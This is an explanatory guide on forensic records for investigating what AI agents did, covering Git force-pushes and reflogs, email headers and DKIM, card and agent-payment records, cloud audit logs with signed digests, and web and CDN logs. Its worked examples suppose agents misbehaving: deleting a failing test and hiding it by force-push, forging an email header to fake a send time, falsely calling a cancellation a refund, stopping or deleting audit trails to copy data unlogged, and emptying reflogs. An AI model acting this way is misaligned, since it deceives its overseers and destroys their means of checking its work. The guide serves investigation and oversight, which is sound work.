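At 13:45, a colleague uploads (pushes) a commit to GitHub, which hosts Git repositories. An agent downloads it and adds commit A on top of it, deleting a failing test. The agent pushes A at 14:03. At 14:11 it amends the commit, creating a new version, B, that keeps the test, and force-pushes B. A force-push replaces the branch's latest commit even when the new one does not descend from it, so anyone who opens the branch now sees B and no sign of A.

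If the agent could get the colleague's commit only from GitHub, it made A between 13:45 and 14:03 by GitHub's clock, regardless of the dates recorded in A. Evidence that A existed may survive in four places.

| Place | What survives | Usual lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's local repository | Reflog entries for the commit and the amendment, and A itself | 30 days, then until the next clean-up |
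| GitHub's audit log | The two pushes | 7 days |
| A clone (copy) that a colleague updated between the pushes | A itself, and a reflog entry if the colleague updates again | As above, or indefinitely if the colleague built on A |
| The build system | The hash it built, the start time and the output | Depends on the service; GitHub Actions has used 90 days by default |

The reflog is Git's local list of where each branch has pointed. Git's documentation gives 90 days as the default lifetime of an entry, but *git reflog* (Hamano) lists only 30 days for entries no longer in the branch's history, such as A's. Git does not delete a commit while the reflog lists it. Afterwards, Git's clean-up command can remove the commit if the stored copy is more than two weeks old. Git normally counts that age from when it stored the copy, so one clean-up may remove both the entry and the commit.

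These deletions happen only when the clean-up runs, so copying the disk early can preserve older entries. An agent with access to the repository can also empty the reflog immediately. Cloning the repository does not copy the reflog, and if the agent worked in a temporary container, the reflog is deleted with the container. The reflog's timestamps are no more trustworthy than the commit's, because Git takes both from the same settings on the user's machine.

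GitHub timestamps the pushes with its own clock. According to GitHub's *What are audit logs?*, it keeps Git events for seven days and most other events for 180 days. GitHub's *Access, capture, and consume your audit logs* defines Git events as pushes, pulls and clones, and notes that the log's web page omits them. Eight days after a force-push, an investigator can still find a settings change from five months ago, but not the force-push, unless the company was exporting the log. Companies that run GitHub on their own servers keep audit logs indefinitely by default. GitHub's *Configuring the audit log for your enterprise* explains how an owner can shorten that period and turn Git events on or off.

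A company can also set up a GitHub webhook, which sends a message to the company's server at every push. The message includes the branch's old and new hashes and whether the push was forced, so it would connect A to B directly. The company decides how long to keep these messages. GitHub often keeps the replaced commit as well, and anyone with access to the repository and the commit's hash may be able to open it. However, an investigator should not count on this.

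Many companies use a build system that compiles and tests the code after each push. If it started building commit A at 14:04, its log records A's hash and shows that A existed by then. The test output is less reliable than the hash and start time because the build runs code from the commit, so an agent that can change the code can also change what the tests print.

### Lines that name an agent

Coding agents often label their own commits. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes the usual form, where the user is listed as the author and a line at the end of the commit message, such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude", names the agent. Less often, the agent is listed as the author. Some agents also add a line saying they generated the commit.

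Such a line is good evidence that an agent took part, but it isn't proof, because anyone can type it. It also doesn't show which session was involved or how much of the code the agent wrote. Because the hash covers the message, nobody can add or remove the line later without changing the commit's identifier. The author field is no more reliable, since it also comes from the user's machine. The host's record of the account that pushed the commit is stronger evidence, because pushing normally requires that account's credentials.

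Researchers who count agent commits rely heavily on these labels. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) searched author and co-author fields for text such as "claude", "cursor" and "copilot", regardless of capitalisation. Such a search could also match a person named Claude. *Agentic Much?* (2026) recognised 63 agents using 79 rules based on author names, plus others based on files, branches and labels. It counts a commit as human if the user removed every sign of the agent.

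Users can easily remove the label that credits an agent. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code lets users replace it with any text and that Cursor, another coding agent, lets them turn it off. Visual Studio Code, a code editor, changed its default for crediting Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, in three consecutive releases. In an existing dataset of 6,618 proposed code changes labelled as human work, 5 percent explicitly mentioned an agent.

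Horikawa and colleagues then tested whether software could recognise agent commits without the labels. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories, used the labels to sort recent commits into agent and human, and removed the labels before training several detectors. The detector that did best on the full test set used the words in the commit message and the code. It had a 0.859 chance of ranking a random agent commit above a random human one, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

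However, agent commits made up only 5.9 percent of the test set, so the detector was usually wrong when it flagged a commit. Out of 1,000 commits, about 59 would have an agent's label. The detector would flag about 88 commits, 29 by agents and 59 by humans, and miss the other 30 agent commits. The human group probably includes some unlabelled agent work, so the true error rate may be lower, but these data can't show by how much.

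The detectors relied mainly on long messages and large changes to identify agent commits. Claude Code's typical commit message had 73 words, compared with 10 for human commits. When the researchers compared Claude Code's commits with human ones of similar size, the best detector's score fell from 0.860 to 0.600. It fell to 0.524, barely better than guessing, when the detector had not been trained on Claude Code's commits. An agent told to write short messages might be even harder to detect.

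A contributor to an open-source media player proposed a change to 95 files that added 8,770 lines, and the maintainer rejected it as probably AI-generated. The contributor replied that AI tools had only provided autocompletion. The commits had no agent label, and Horikawa and colleagues concluded that the available evidence was not enough to determine which account was right.

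## Email headers and payment records

An email or a card payment usually passes through several companies that each keep their own record, while a commit can stay inside one company's systems.

### Reading an email's path

An email passes from one mail server to the next until it reaches the one that holds the recipient's mailbox. Under *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2008), every server that receives the message must add a line starting with "Received:" at the top of the header, the block of fields above the text. It must not change the Received lines already there. Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *5.2.8 DATA Command* reproduces both rules from a 1989 standard. Because each server adds its line above the others, an investigator reads the path from the bottom up.

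A Received line normally contains the name that the sending machine gave for itself, its network address, the receiving server's name, a queue number and a time. The sending machine can give any name, but the address is harder to fake because the receiving server takes it from the connection.

A sender can also add fake Received lines to a message before sending it. Trustworthy servers leave these in place and add their own lines above them. The investigator therefore starts at the top, with the line from the recipient's server, and reads down until they reach a line that a trustworthy server didn't write. The last trustworthy line gives the address of the machine that passed the message to that server, and any line below it could be fake.

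Suppose a company tells an agent to send a legal notice by 09:00. The agent sends it at 09:20 and adds a false Received line, timestamped 08:55, at the bottom of the email's headers. The notice now seems to have spent 25 minutes in transit. If the company's own mail server is trustworthy, its Received line shows that it received the message at 09:20. The 08:55 line is not evidence of an earlier sending time unless a log from the server it names confirms it.

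### A hop that takes negative time

Suppose an agent emails a customer, who later supplies the message with its full header. Trustworthy servers wrote all three Received lines.

| Position in header | Server that added the line | Timestamp | Same time in UTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | The customer's mail server | 12:02:11 +0200 | 10:02:11 |
| Middle | A relay, which passes on mail for the company | 10:04:40 +0000 | 10:04:40 |
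| Bottom | The company's mail server | 05:02:07 −0500 | 10:02:07 |

The message seems to take 153 seconds to get from the company's server to the relay, then minus 149 seconds to get from the relay to the customer's server. It can't have arrived before it left, so the relay's clock was at least 149 seconds ahead of the customer's. By the same reasoning, the relay's clock was at most 153 seconds ahead of the company's. If the company's and the customer's clocks agreed, the relay's clock was between 149 and 153 seconds fast, give or take a second for rounding, and the whole journey took about four seconds.

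The relay's clock may instead have been right, in which case the message waited about two and a half minutes at the company's server and the customer's clock was slow by about the same amount. This is less likely because the delay and the clock error would have to almost cancel out. Other emails can show which clock was wrong. If mail from unrelated senders also seems to reach the customer's server before it left, the customer's clock is slow. If the relay's mail to other recipients shows the same negative hop, the relay's clock is fast, and the investigator can subtract about 151 seconds from the relay's other log entries from around that time.

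### Finding the same email in several logs

The Message-ID is an email header that the sending software normally creates, and the email format standard requires each one to be unique. It usually stays the same as the message passes from server to server, and a reply normally repeats it in a field called In-Reply-To. If the agent's trace contains the Message-ID, it is the best join key (a value in two records that lets an investigator link them). Often the trace won't contain it, because some email-sending services replace the Message-ID with their own and a mail provider's API may return only an internal number to the agent.

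Each server also gives the message a queue number, which it writes in its own log and usually in its Received line. Many servers return this number to the sending server when they accept a message. The company's log might show that the relay accepted the email as K81, and the relay's log would show what happened to K81. Some servers reuse queue numbers, so the times in the two logs should also match.

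Large mail providers let a customer's administrators search a summary of these logs, which Microsoft calls a message trace. It typically lists each message's sender, recipient, time and outcome. It can show blind-copied recipients, whom the header normally leaves out, and messages that never arrived. If an agent deletes an email from the Sent folder, the entry stays in the trace. An outcome of "delivered" means that the receiving system accepted the message, not that anyone opened it.

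### DKIM signatures as evidence

Received lines document an email's route, and a DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) signature protects its contents. The sending organisation's mail server hashes the email's body and uses a private key to sign the hash together with chosen header fields, which must include the From field. The organisation publishes the matching public key in the domain name system, the internet's directory of names. Anyone who has the full message can fetch the public key and check the signature.

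Suppose an agent's trace contains an email offering a customer a $50 credit, but the customer's copy offers $500. If the customer's copy has a valid signature from the company's domain, the company's mail system signed the $500 version and the customer did not edit it, so the trace is wrong or incomplete. An optional setting can limit the signature to the first part of the body, so the investigator should check that the signature covers the disputed figure.

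A mail server adds a DKIM signature to whatever an authorised account submits, and one key may serve every employee and program in the company, so the signature doesn't identify the agent. It also doesn't cover the delivery address that servers pass to each other, so it can't prove who received the message. A failed check doesn't prove tampering, because a mailing list that adds a footer will also break the signature.

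Companies replace their keys from time to time and may withdraw the old public key, so an investigator should save it early. Without the key, nobody can repeat the check, but the receiving server may have recorded the result of its own check in a header field called Authentication-Results. A sender can forge that field, so it is reliable only if a trusted server added it.

### One card payment from authorisation to refund

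Suppose a customer pays a shop $80 by card on Monday, and the shop's support agent refunds the money on Friday. The shop's payment processor connects it to an acquirer (the shop's bank), which reaches the issuer (the customer's bank) through a card network such as Visa.

| Stage | What happens | Who records it | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation, Monday | The issuer approves the payment and reserves $80 | All five parties | The processor's payment and request numbers, the network's transaction number, the issuer's approval code |
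| Capture, Tuesday | The shop sends the goods and tells the processor to collect the money | Shop and processor | The same payment number and a new request number |
| Settlement, Wednesday | The acquirer submits the charge through the network, and the banks move the money | Acquirer, network and issuer; the processor reports the payout to the shop | The acquirer reference number |
| Refund, Friday | The processor starts a new transaction in the opposite direction, which settles over the next few days | All five parties | A refund number, a new request number and normally a new acquirer reference number |

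The request number is the closest link to the agent's trace, because it identifies a single call to the processor's API. The processor's log of that request usually shows the amount, the time and the API key. The banks don't normally see the request number and use the acquirer reference number instead. The acquirer attaches this number to the transaction for settlement, and the network passes it to the issuer. If the shop says it sent a refund that the customer can't find, the issuer can search for the acquirer reference number.

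A successful refund call shows that the processor accepted the request, but only the issuer's record shows that the money reached the customer's account. If the agent cancels the payment before capture, the issuer releases the reserved $80. The records will then contain no refund and no acquirer reference number, even if the agent told the customer that it had issued a "refund".

Payment software also uses idempotency keys to avoid paying twice. The shop's software attaches a key, which is a value it chooses, to the payment request. If the connection fails and the software tries again with the same key, the processor returns the result of the original request and moves no more money. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* requires processors to reject a request that reuses a key with different details.

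These keys can help explain a duplicate refund. Suppose the trace shows one refund call but the processor paid out twice, under two keys. If the shop's software creates one key per tool call, the agent probably made a second call that is missing from the trace. If the software creates a new key for every network attempt, an automatic retry could have caused the second refund, and the agent may have made only one call. To tell these cases apart, the investigator needs the software's code as well as the payment records.

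### Signed records for purchases by agents

An ordinary card record doesn't show whether a person or an agent chose to buy. Since 2025, payment and AI companies have designed records that include more detail about what the customer authorised.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates, which are digitally signed authorisations. The first version had an Intent Mandate and a Cart Mandate, according to Constellation Research's *Google's Agent Payments Protocol fleshes out AI agent commerce*. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* replaces them with a Checkout Mandate for the goods and a Payment Mandate for the money. When the customer is present, a purchase works like this:

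1. The merchant signs the final checkout, which would normally list the items and prices.
2. The agent prepares the two mandates. Both contain a hash of the signed checkout, so neither can be moved to a different purchase.
3. The customer approves them on a "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary code controls, with no language model involved. This produces the signed mandates.
4. The merchant and the payment companies check the mandates and return receipts, including when they reject one.

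If the customer won't be present, they approve limits in advance in an "open" mandate, which includes the agent's public key. The agent later signs the final purchase with the matching private key, and the merchant checks that the purchase falls within the limits.

In a dispute under AP2, the agent and the merchant can each supply the Checkout Mandate. The agent, the processor, the card network and the company that provided the payment credentials can each supply the Payment Mandate. If the agent's copy of either mandate is lost, another party may still have one, but AP2 doesn't set how long anyone must keep their copies.

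AP2 also lets one company fill several or all of the roles, in which case several copies may come from a single source. A merchant may accept a signature from an approved agent provider in place of the customer's own, and the evidence that the customer agreed then comes from the company behind the agent. An agent must not present an open mandate again unless the previous attempt failed, but two merchants who received the same mandate could each find the signatures valid. An investigator could catch this reuse by comparing the merchants' copies.

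Mastercard's Verifiable Intent follows a similar design. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) introduced it as a joint project with Google. In the draft specification, *Verifiable Intent* (Mastercard, 2026), the card provider signs a credential that links the customer to a key on their device, and the customer uses that key to sign their instructions. If the agent shops alone, it signs the result with its own key in two linked parts, one with payment details for the network and one with checkout details for the merchant. An investigator may need both parts, because neither the network nor the merchant gets the whole record.

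Software can enforce the customer's limits on the amount and the merchant, but Mastercard treats product name, brand, colour and size as background information. An agent could therefore buy running shoes in the wrong size and still leave a complete set of valid signatures, as long as the shop and the price were within those limits.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payment processor Stripe, records less about the customer's wishes. OpenAI sends the merchant's processor the card details with an allowance for one purchase, which specifies the merchant, the checkout session, the maximum amount and an expiry time. The processor returns a payment token, and OpenAI passes it to the merchant. OpenAI's signature on its request to the processor binds OpenAI to the allowance, but the customer signs nothing. OpenAI and the processor are the natural places to look for the request, which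 also has a request number, an idempotency key and a timestamp. Settlement and refunds leave the usual card records.

Some signatures wouldn't convince an outsider. Checkout.com's *Agentic Commerce Protocol*, another processor's version, uses HMAC-SHA256, in which both sides hold the same secret key. Either side could have produced the signature, so it can't settle a dispute between them.

Visa's scheme covers an earlier step, the agent's web request to the merchant. Under Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, the agent signs this request and the merchant checks the signature with the agent's public key. Visa says the signed information can include the agent's interest in a specific product and data for recognising the customer. The signature links the request to an approved agent, but the agent itself supplies the statement of intent. The signature is useful later only if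 the merchant, or a company that runs its website, stored it with the request.

### How common these records are in late 2026

Most investigators won't find a signed mandate. Hobart-Williams (2026), in *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*, reports an estimate, cited by Mastercard in July, that agents handle 0.4 percent of online purchases worldwide and 0.2 percent of their value. Visa had nearly 50 live AI partners in October, but its chief executive called the business "very small". The purchase figures overstate how often a mandate exists, because an agent can buy without one by typing a card number into an ordinary checkout page.

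AP2 and Verifiable Intent are still changing. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body for authentication standards, announced in April that it would draw on both to develop common specifications. Mastercard has used Verifiable Intent in at least one live purchase, a cup of coffee, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments*. Visa has announced that its protocol is in a live pilot for paying business invoices. In November, Visa (2026) opened its wider testing programme for agent payments to more than 140 merchants and payment companies, alongside over 175 card issuers.

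The OpenAI-Stripe protocol was the first to reach shoppers, through Instant Checkout in ChatGPT. Walmart offered about 200,000 products there but withdrew after customers bought at roughly a third of the rate on its own website (Albu, 2026, *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms*). Instant Checkout ended in March 2026, according to Eco's vendor guide *ACP Agentic Commerce Protocol explained*, though work on the protocol continued.

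OpenAI tried again on November 13 with ChatGPT Wallet, initially for US Pro subscribers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check for every purchase. According to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*, the customer reviews the items and total, then confirms with a face or fingerprint scan, which creates a record of what they authorised. The network then issues a token with its own card number. An investigator who searches the merchant's records for the customer's real card number could therefore miss the purchase.

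### Who made the decision

Email and payment records show that a message or payment went through, but they rarely show who decided to send it. As with databases, giving the agent its own account would separate its actions from an employee's, but the records would still not show whether the agent followed its user's instructions, misunderstood them or obeyed text that someone had planted in a web page.

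A signed mandate can narrow this down by showing which purchase or limits somebody approved. It can't show that they read the screen before touching the fingerprint sensor, or that a purchase within the limits was what they wanted. Visa tested 22 AI models on 15 shopping tasks in which the model had to find out what the customer needed. The models failed 42.8 percent of the runs, and 54 percent of the failed runs still ended in a purchase. The tests did not include real checkout and payment. If they had, the payment records could have looked the same whether or not the television was suitable, and an investigator would have needed the conversation to tell.

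## Cloud audit logs and API provider logs

Many companies rent their servers, storage and databases from a cloud platform, and an agent manages these resources by sending requests to the platform's API. The platform can log each request in a place the agent normally can't edit. These audit logs cover the control plane, which creates, changes and deletes resources, much better than the data plane, which reads and writes their contents.

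Amazon Web Services (AWS) launched CloudTrail on November 13, 2013 (AWS, 2013). It records API calls on a customer's account and delivers the log files to the customer's own storage. Customers originally had to turn it on, but AWS later enabled it for everyone, initially with seven days of history. Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure now keep similar logs, so a basic record of control-plane changes usually exists even if nobody prepared for an incident.

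### Reading one CloudTrail event

AWS's *CloudTrail log file examples* includes an event from July 2023 in which a user called Nikki stopped two virtual servers. Its main fields are:

| Field | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| eventTime | July 19, 2023, 21:14:20 UTC | When the request finished, by the clock of the AWS machine that handled it |
| userIdentity | Nikki, with an account number and a key number | The credential behind the request |
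| sourceIPAddress | 192.0.2.0 | The network address the request came from |
| userAgent | AWS's command-line program, version 2.13.5 | The client software, as the client described itself |
| eventName | StopInstances | The operation |
| requestParameters | Two server numbers, and "force" set to false | What the caller asked for |
| responseElements | Both servers "stopping", previously "running" | What the service returned |
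| requestID | A long number beginning c308a950 | The number the service gave this request |

The time in a CloudTrail record marks the end of the request, according to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*, so an investigator should compare it with the end of the agent's tool call. AWS services generally synchronise their clocks, so a large offset more likely comes from the clock on the agent's machine.

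The log's description of the client software is weak evidence, because the client supplies this text and can put anything in it. Even an accurate description may not show whether an agent or a person ran a command, since a coding agent that runs AWS's command-line program leaves much the same text as a person typing the command.

The response shows that the servers had begun to stop, not that they had stopped. For read-only requests the response field is empty, so if an agent lists every user in an account, the log contains the request but not the list. AWS also removes some secrets. In another of its examples, a user creates an encryption key, and the log contains the key's fingerprint but not the key. CloudTrail normally omits the request parameters if they exceed 100 kilobytes.

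CloudTrail also records failed requests, with an error code and a message. One of AWS's examples is an attempt to change a trail that doesn't exist. A run of "access denied" errors, which a log of successful changes would omit, can show that an agent was testing what its credentials allowed.

One tool call can produce many events. CloudFormation, for example, is an AWS service that builds resources from a template. When an agent asks it to create servers and databases, it makes further calls to other services. CloudTrail records these calls too and marks them with the name of the service that made them. An investigator who counts each event as a separate decision by the agent would overcount its decisions.

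Some actions also leave a record in a second account. When one AWS account uses an encryption key that belongs to another, each account receives an event, and both events contain the same ID. If the agent's credentials work only in the first account, the agent cannot access the key owner's record.

### What each cloud logs by default

AWS, Google Cloud and Azure all record changes to resources by default but leave out most reads and writes of stored data. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* describes a 90-day record of management events, which are control-plane requests. To keep events longer or to record data events, a customer can create a trail, which delivers log files to the customer's storage. Google Cloud divides its audit logs by type, as its *Cloud Audit Logs overview* describes, and customers can't turn off the log of configuration changes. Azure's default record is the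 activity log.

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | Management events | Configuration changes, and requests refused under a security policy | Changes and other actions somebody started, but usually not reads |
| Customer must switch on | Data events, such as reading or writing a stored file | Data Access logs, which cover reads of configuration and reads and writes of stored data | Resource logs, which cover operations such as reading a secret from a key vault or querying a database |
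| Delivery delay | About 5 minutes on average for a trail, not guaranteed | No figure in Google's overview | Usually 3 to 20 minutes |
| Default retention | 90 days; trail files stay until the customer deletes them | 400 days for configuration changes, 30 days for Data Access logs | 90 days |
| Protection against alteration | Nobody can edit the 90-day history; signed digests can expose changes to trail files | Customers can't delete the log of configuration changes, and can lock logs they set up themselves | Customers can't change or delete entries |

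Google's Data Access logs are on by default only for BigQuery, its data-analysis service. Google says these logs can be very large, and AWS may charge extra for logging data events, so many companies have a reason to leave this logging off. If an agent copies a thousand customer files from ordinary cloud storage, none of the three default logs will normally record it.

A search of the default AWS history is also limited to one account in one Region (a geographical group of data centres), and it can filter by only one attribute besides time. If an agent might have created servers anywhere in the world, the investigator has to repeat the search for each Region. CloudTrail Lake allows wider searches, but AWS closed it to new customers on May 31, 2026. Companies that don't already use it can send a trail's files to their own search software.

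Delivery delays affect which records investigators can collect during an incident. AWS's *How CloudTrail works* gives an average delivery delay of five minutes for trails, but a log file can contain events from any earlier time. CloudTrail can also add a correction to an event it has already delivered. An investigator who copies the files ten minutes after a deletion should copy them again later and sort the events by event time, not by position in the files.

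An agent with administrator's rights can stop a trail, but it can't remove the evidence from the 90-day history, which is separate from any trail. That history contains no data events, so if the agent stops the trail, copies the customer files and restarts it, the investigator will find the stop and the restart there, but not the copying. Companies with several AWS accounts can reduce this risk by setting up one trail for the whole organisation, which ordinary member accounts can't modify or delete.

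### Signed digest files

A trail's files need extra protection because they are in storage that the customer controls, and an agent may hold credentials for that storage. CloudTrail protects them with signed digest files. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* describes how these work:

1. CloudTrail computes a hash of every log file it delivers.
2. Each hour, it creates a digest file that lists the log files delivered in that hour and their hashes. The digest also includes the previous digest's hash and signature.
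3. CloudTrail signs the digest with a private key.

If an agent edits a log file to remove the record of a deletion, the file's hash no longer matches the one in the digest. If the agent also changes the hash in the digest, the digest's signature no longer verifies, and the agent can't create a new one without the private key. If it deletes the whole digest, the next digest still refers to the missing one.

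Digests can also help after someone deletes a log file. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* shows that a digest contains the times of the oldest and newest events in each log file. In its example, one file covers 14:42:27 to 14:52:27. If that file disappeared, an investigator would know which ten minutes of events to look for in other records. The default history might still contain the management events from that period, but it wouldn't contain the data events.

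CloudTrail creates a digest even for an hour with no activity. An empty digest with a valid signature is evidence that CloudTrail delivered no log files in that hour, so the investigator can tell a quiet hour from one whose files somebody deleted. The agent may still have acted during that hour if the trail didn't cover its actions.

The standard checking program starts with the latest digest and works backwards. An investigator who reads only the last line of its summary might think that every log file had passed. In sample output published by AWS (2026), that line reports "63/63" log files as valid, although only 22 of 23 digests are valid. The 63 don't include any files listed only in the invalid digest, because the program can't check them.

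The digest chain can break without tampering. Wrong permissions on the storage can stop CloudTrail from delivering digests, and it may later deliver the missing ones out of order. Turning off validation or logging also breaks the chain. In AWS's example, a customer turns validation off from noon on January 2 until noon on January 10, and CloudTrail never creates digests for the log files from that period. The new chain begins with a digest that has no predecessor, so finding one long after the company set up the trail is a reason to ask who turned validation off.

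The chain protects a digest only after a later digest refers to it. If an agent deletes the trail and then the trail's final digest, no later digest will reveal the loss, but the 90-day history should still contain the request that deleted the trail.

As with any signed log, a valid signature shows only that the file hasn't changed since CloudTrail delivered it, not that it was complete or correct before then. AWS says a validated file can establish that particular credentials performed an action. That does not identify who was using them.

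Log file validation is on by default for trails created on AWS's website, but command-line users must turn it on themselves, according to AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail*. An investigator should run the check before moving the log files, because the standard program can't validate moved or downloaded files.

### Many agents behind one credential

Suppose a company runs 12 support agents on AWS, all through a role called SupportAgent. A role is an identity with a set of permissions, and a program takes it on by using temporary credentials from AWS. At 14:02:10, somebody deletes a database. The audit log entry contains the role SupportAgent and the session name "agent", which all 12 agents use.

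Three agents were running at that moment. The traces of A and C contain no deletion, and B's trace stops at 14:01:50. B may have made the deletion, but the traces of A and C may also be incomplete, and an engineer who can use the role may have typed the command. The source address and client software might distinguish the engineer from the agents, but they probably won't distinguish the agents from one another if all 12 run the same software behind one network address.

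A unique session name for each run would solve this. The program that takes on a role chooses the name, and later events show it next to the role, according to AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*. If the harness had used the run number, the event would contain SupportAgent/run-4471, and the company could look up which agent that was.

Session names are less helpful when an agent switches roles. Suppose run 4471 takes on another role, DatabaseAdmin, under the session name "maintenance", and then deletes the database. The deletion event contains DatabaseAdmin/maintenance, which doesn't identify the run. AWS has a separate field, source identity, for this case. If the harness sets it to "run-4471" at the start, AWS carries it over to the new role and includes it in the deletion event.

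Without a source identity, the investigator has to find the earlier event in which run 4471 requested the DatabaseAdmin role. That event may contain the ID of the temporary key AWS issued, which the investigator can then look for in the deletion event. But AWS warns that the key ID may be missing or blank for security reasons.

If each run has its own temporary credentials, events can also show when AWS issued them. If A's credentials were issued at 13:10, B's at 13:45 and C's at 13:52, the issue time alone can identify the run. If the agents share one permanent key, the investigator can't use the key number or issue time to tell their runs apart.

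According to AWS's *Logging IAM and Amazon STS API calls with Amazon CloudTrail*, a company can write a role's rules to require a session name or a source identity in every request for the role. The harness should make the request, because an agent might be able to enter another run's number. Even then, sub-agents in the same run will look alike unless the harness gives each its own session.

Coding agents on a programmer's laptop often use the programmer's login. If Alice's agent deletes a server, the log entry contains Alice's name, just as if she had deleted it herself. Giving the agent a separate role would distinguish its actions from hers. AWS also has a field for the account number of an outside company to which a customer has temporarily delegated access. An investigator can use this field to tell the company's actions from the customer's, but not to identify which of the company's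 agents was responsible.

On Google Cloud, an agent normally acts through a service account, and the log contains that account's email address. Agents that share a service account are just as hard to tell apart. The network address may not help either, because the log replaces it with "private" for requests between Google's own services and with "gce-internal-ip" for some virtual machines without an external address.

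### Logs from services the agent uses as tools

Agents also call services outside the company's cloud platform, such as a ticketing system or a mapping service. The provider usually logs the time, the API key, the operation, whether it succeeded and a request ID. Customers may see only part of what the provider records.

Quoting the request ID is often the easiest way to ask for that detail. Amazon S3 returns two identifiers in the headers of each response, and AWS support can use them to trace the request. A harness that saves only the response body loses both, although CloudTrail may still have them. The request ID is also the best way to match a tool call to the service's log, if the trace contains it.

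Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to other software. An MCP server receives the model's tool call and passes a request to the service. If the server uses its own credential, its log may be the only record linking the request to the agent. Google Cloud runs MCP servers for its own products and records their tool calls in Data Access logs, which the customer must switch on. Without those logs, the investigator can still see any configuration changes the agent made, but may be unable to tell that they came through MCP.

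### What the model provider holds

The API provider that serves the model may hold prompts and tool calls that the deploying company failed to keep. Its logs are a first-hand record of which tool calls the model produced. If the provider's record is complete and a local trace contains a tool call missing from it, the harness or someone else added that call.

If an agent resends the whole conversation with each request, as Codex does, one surviving request from late in a run may be enough to recover most of the run, unless compaction had already replaced the earlier part. If several requests survive, an investigator can compare them to find changes to the history, such as a tool result that is "refund failed" in request 15 but "refund succeeded" in the same place in request 30.

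The provider's timestamps can also supply times for a trace that has none. Suppose the model's request to delete the database left the provider at 14:02:08, and the next prompt, containing the result, arrived at 14:02:12. The tool must have returned that result within those four seconds by the provider's clock. A CloudTrail event at 14:02:10 fits if the two clocks agree to within a second or two. This method doesn't work for a script the agent left running in the background.

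The deploying company usually can't download all of this itself. What it can export depends on the product:

- Usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic break down the amount of text processed by model, API key and period. They contain no prompts, but they can show that a key was busy during a gap in the trace.
- OpenAI's Responses API, which many agents use, stores responses for 30 days by default, and a customer can retrieve one by its number. Customers can turn this storage off, and it doesn't apply to those with zero data retention.
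- ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude Enterprise let companies export employees' conversations for compliance purposes. These exports don't normally include an agent that the company built on the ordinary API.
- Amazon Bedrock, through which AWS customers use models from several companies, can save full prompts and responses to the customer's own storage. This is off by default. CloudTrail records a call to the model, but not the prompt.

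Providers often revise how they log and store data, so an investigator needs the terms and settings that applied on the day of the incident. Turning on storage afterwards won't recover earlier prompts.

Providers may also keep copies of conversations to detect misuse, but customers can't normally download them. These copies matter most when the person running the agent is the suspect, as in the 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic reconstructed from its side of the conversations. If a company runs an openly available model on its own machines, no outside provider has a copy, so the company's records are the only source for the prompts.

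## Website, CDN and bot-management logs as evidence of what a browsing agent accessed

Database logs and default cloud logs leave out most reads, but a web server normally adds a line to its access log when an agent fetches a page. Many sites also record clues about the software behind each request, which matter when someone disputes whether an agent was involved.

### One line of an access log

Suppose a company's support agent opens an online shop's page about returning an order. Apache and nginx, two common web server programs, would typically log the visit like this:

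`203.0.113.24 - - [14/Oct/2026:09:31:07 +0000] "GET /returns?order=5512 HTTP/1.1" 200 18342 "-" "ExampleAgent/1.0"`

A hyphen marks an empty field.

| Part of the line | Meaning | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| 203.0.113.24 | The network address that connected to the server | It may belong to an office gateway or a cloud company that many people share |
| - - | Usernames from older login methods | A customer who logs in through a form on the page doesn't appear here |
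| 14/Oct/2026:09:31:07 +0000 | The date, the time and the difference from UTC | Apache stamps the request's arrival, while nginx stamps the moment it writes the line, after answering |
| GET /returns?order=5512 HTTP/1.1 | The method, the page and the protocol version | If the agent submits a form by POST, the line doesn't include what it typed |
| 200 | The outcome: 200 is success, 304 is "not modified", 403 is a refusal | A site can return 200 with a page that contains only an error message |
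| 18342 | The size of the response in bytes | Compression changes the size |
| "-" | The referrer, meaning the page that linked to this one | The client supplies it and may leave it out |
| "ExampleAgent/1.0" | The user agent, meaning the client's name for itself | The client can put anything here |

The log doesn't contain the page itself. If the shop rewrote its returns policy on October 20, an investigator needs a backup or an older version of the page to know what the agent could have read on October 14.

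Site owners can add fields to the log. One of the most useful is a session cookie, a value that the site gives to a browser and the browser sends back with each request. It links a browser's requests even if the browser's network address changes.

### What a cached copy hides

Many sites use a content delivery network (CDN), a company that keeps copies of their pages on servers around the world and answers each visitor from a nearby one. The site's own machine is called the origin server. In May 2026, 22.7 percent of websites used Cloudflare, which provides a CDN and bot protection, according to a count cited in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026).

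Suppose the shop also has a returns page that is the same for everyone. Browsers may reuse their copy of it for ten minutes, and the CDN may reuse its copy for an hour. Two agents, A and B, open the page four times in total.

| Time | What happens | CDN log | Origin log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:31:07 | A opens the page, and the CDN has no copy | A's address, 200, cache miss | The CDN's address, 200 |
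| 09:33:40 | B opens the page | B's address, 200, cache hit | Nothing |
| 09:36:02 | A opens it again, and its browser reuses its own copy | Nothing | Nothing |
| 09:52:15 | A opens it again, and its browser asks whether the old copy is still good | A's address, 304 | Nothing |

The origin log contains one line for these four visits, and the address on it is the CDN's, so searching that log for either agent's address would find nothing. Even in the CDN's log, a search limited to successful 200 responses would miss the last visit.

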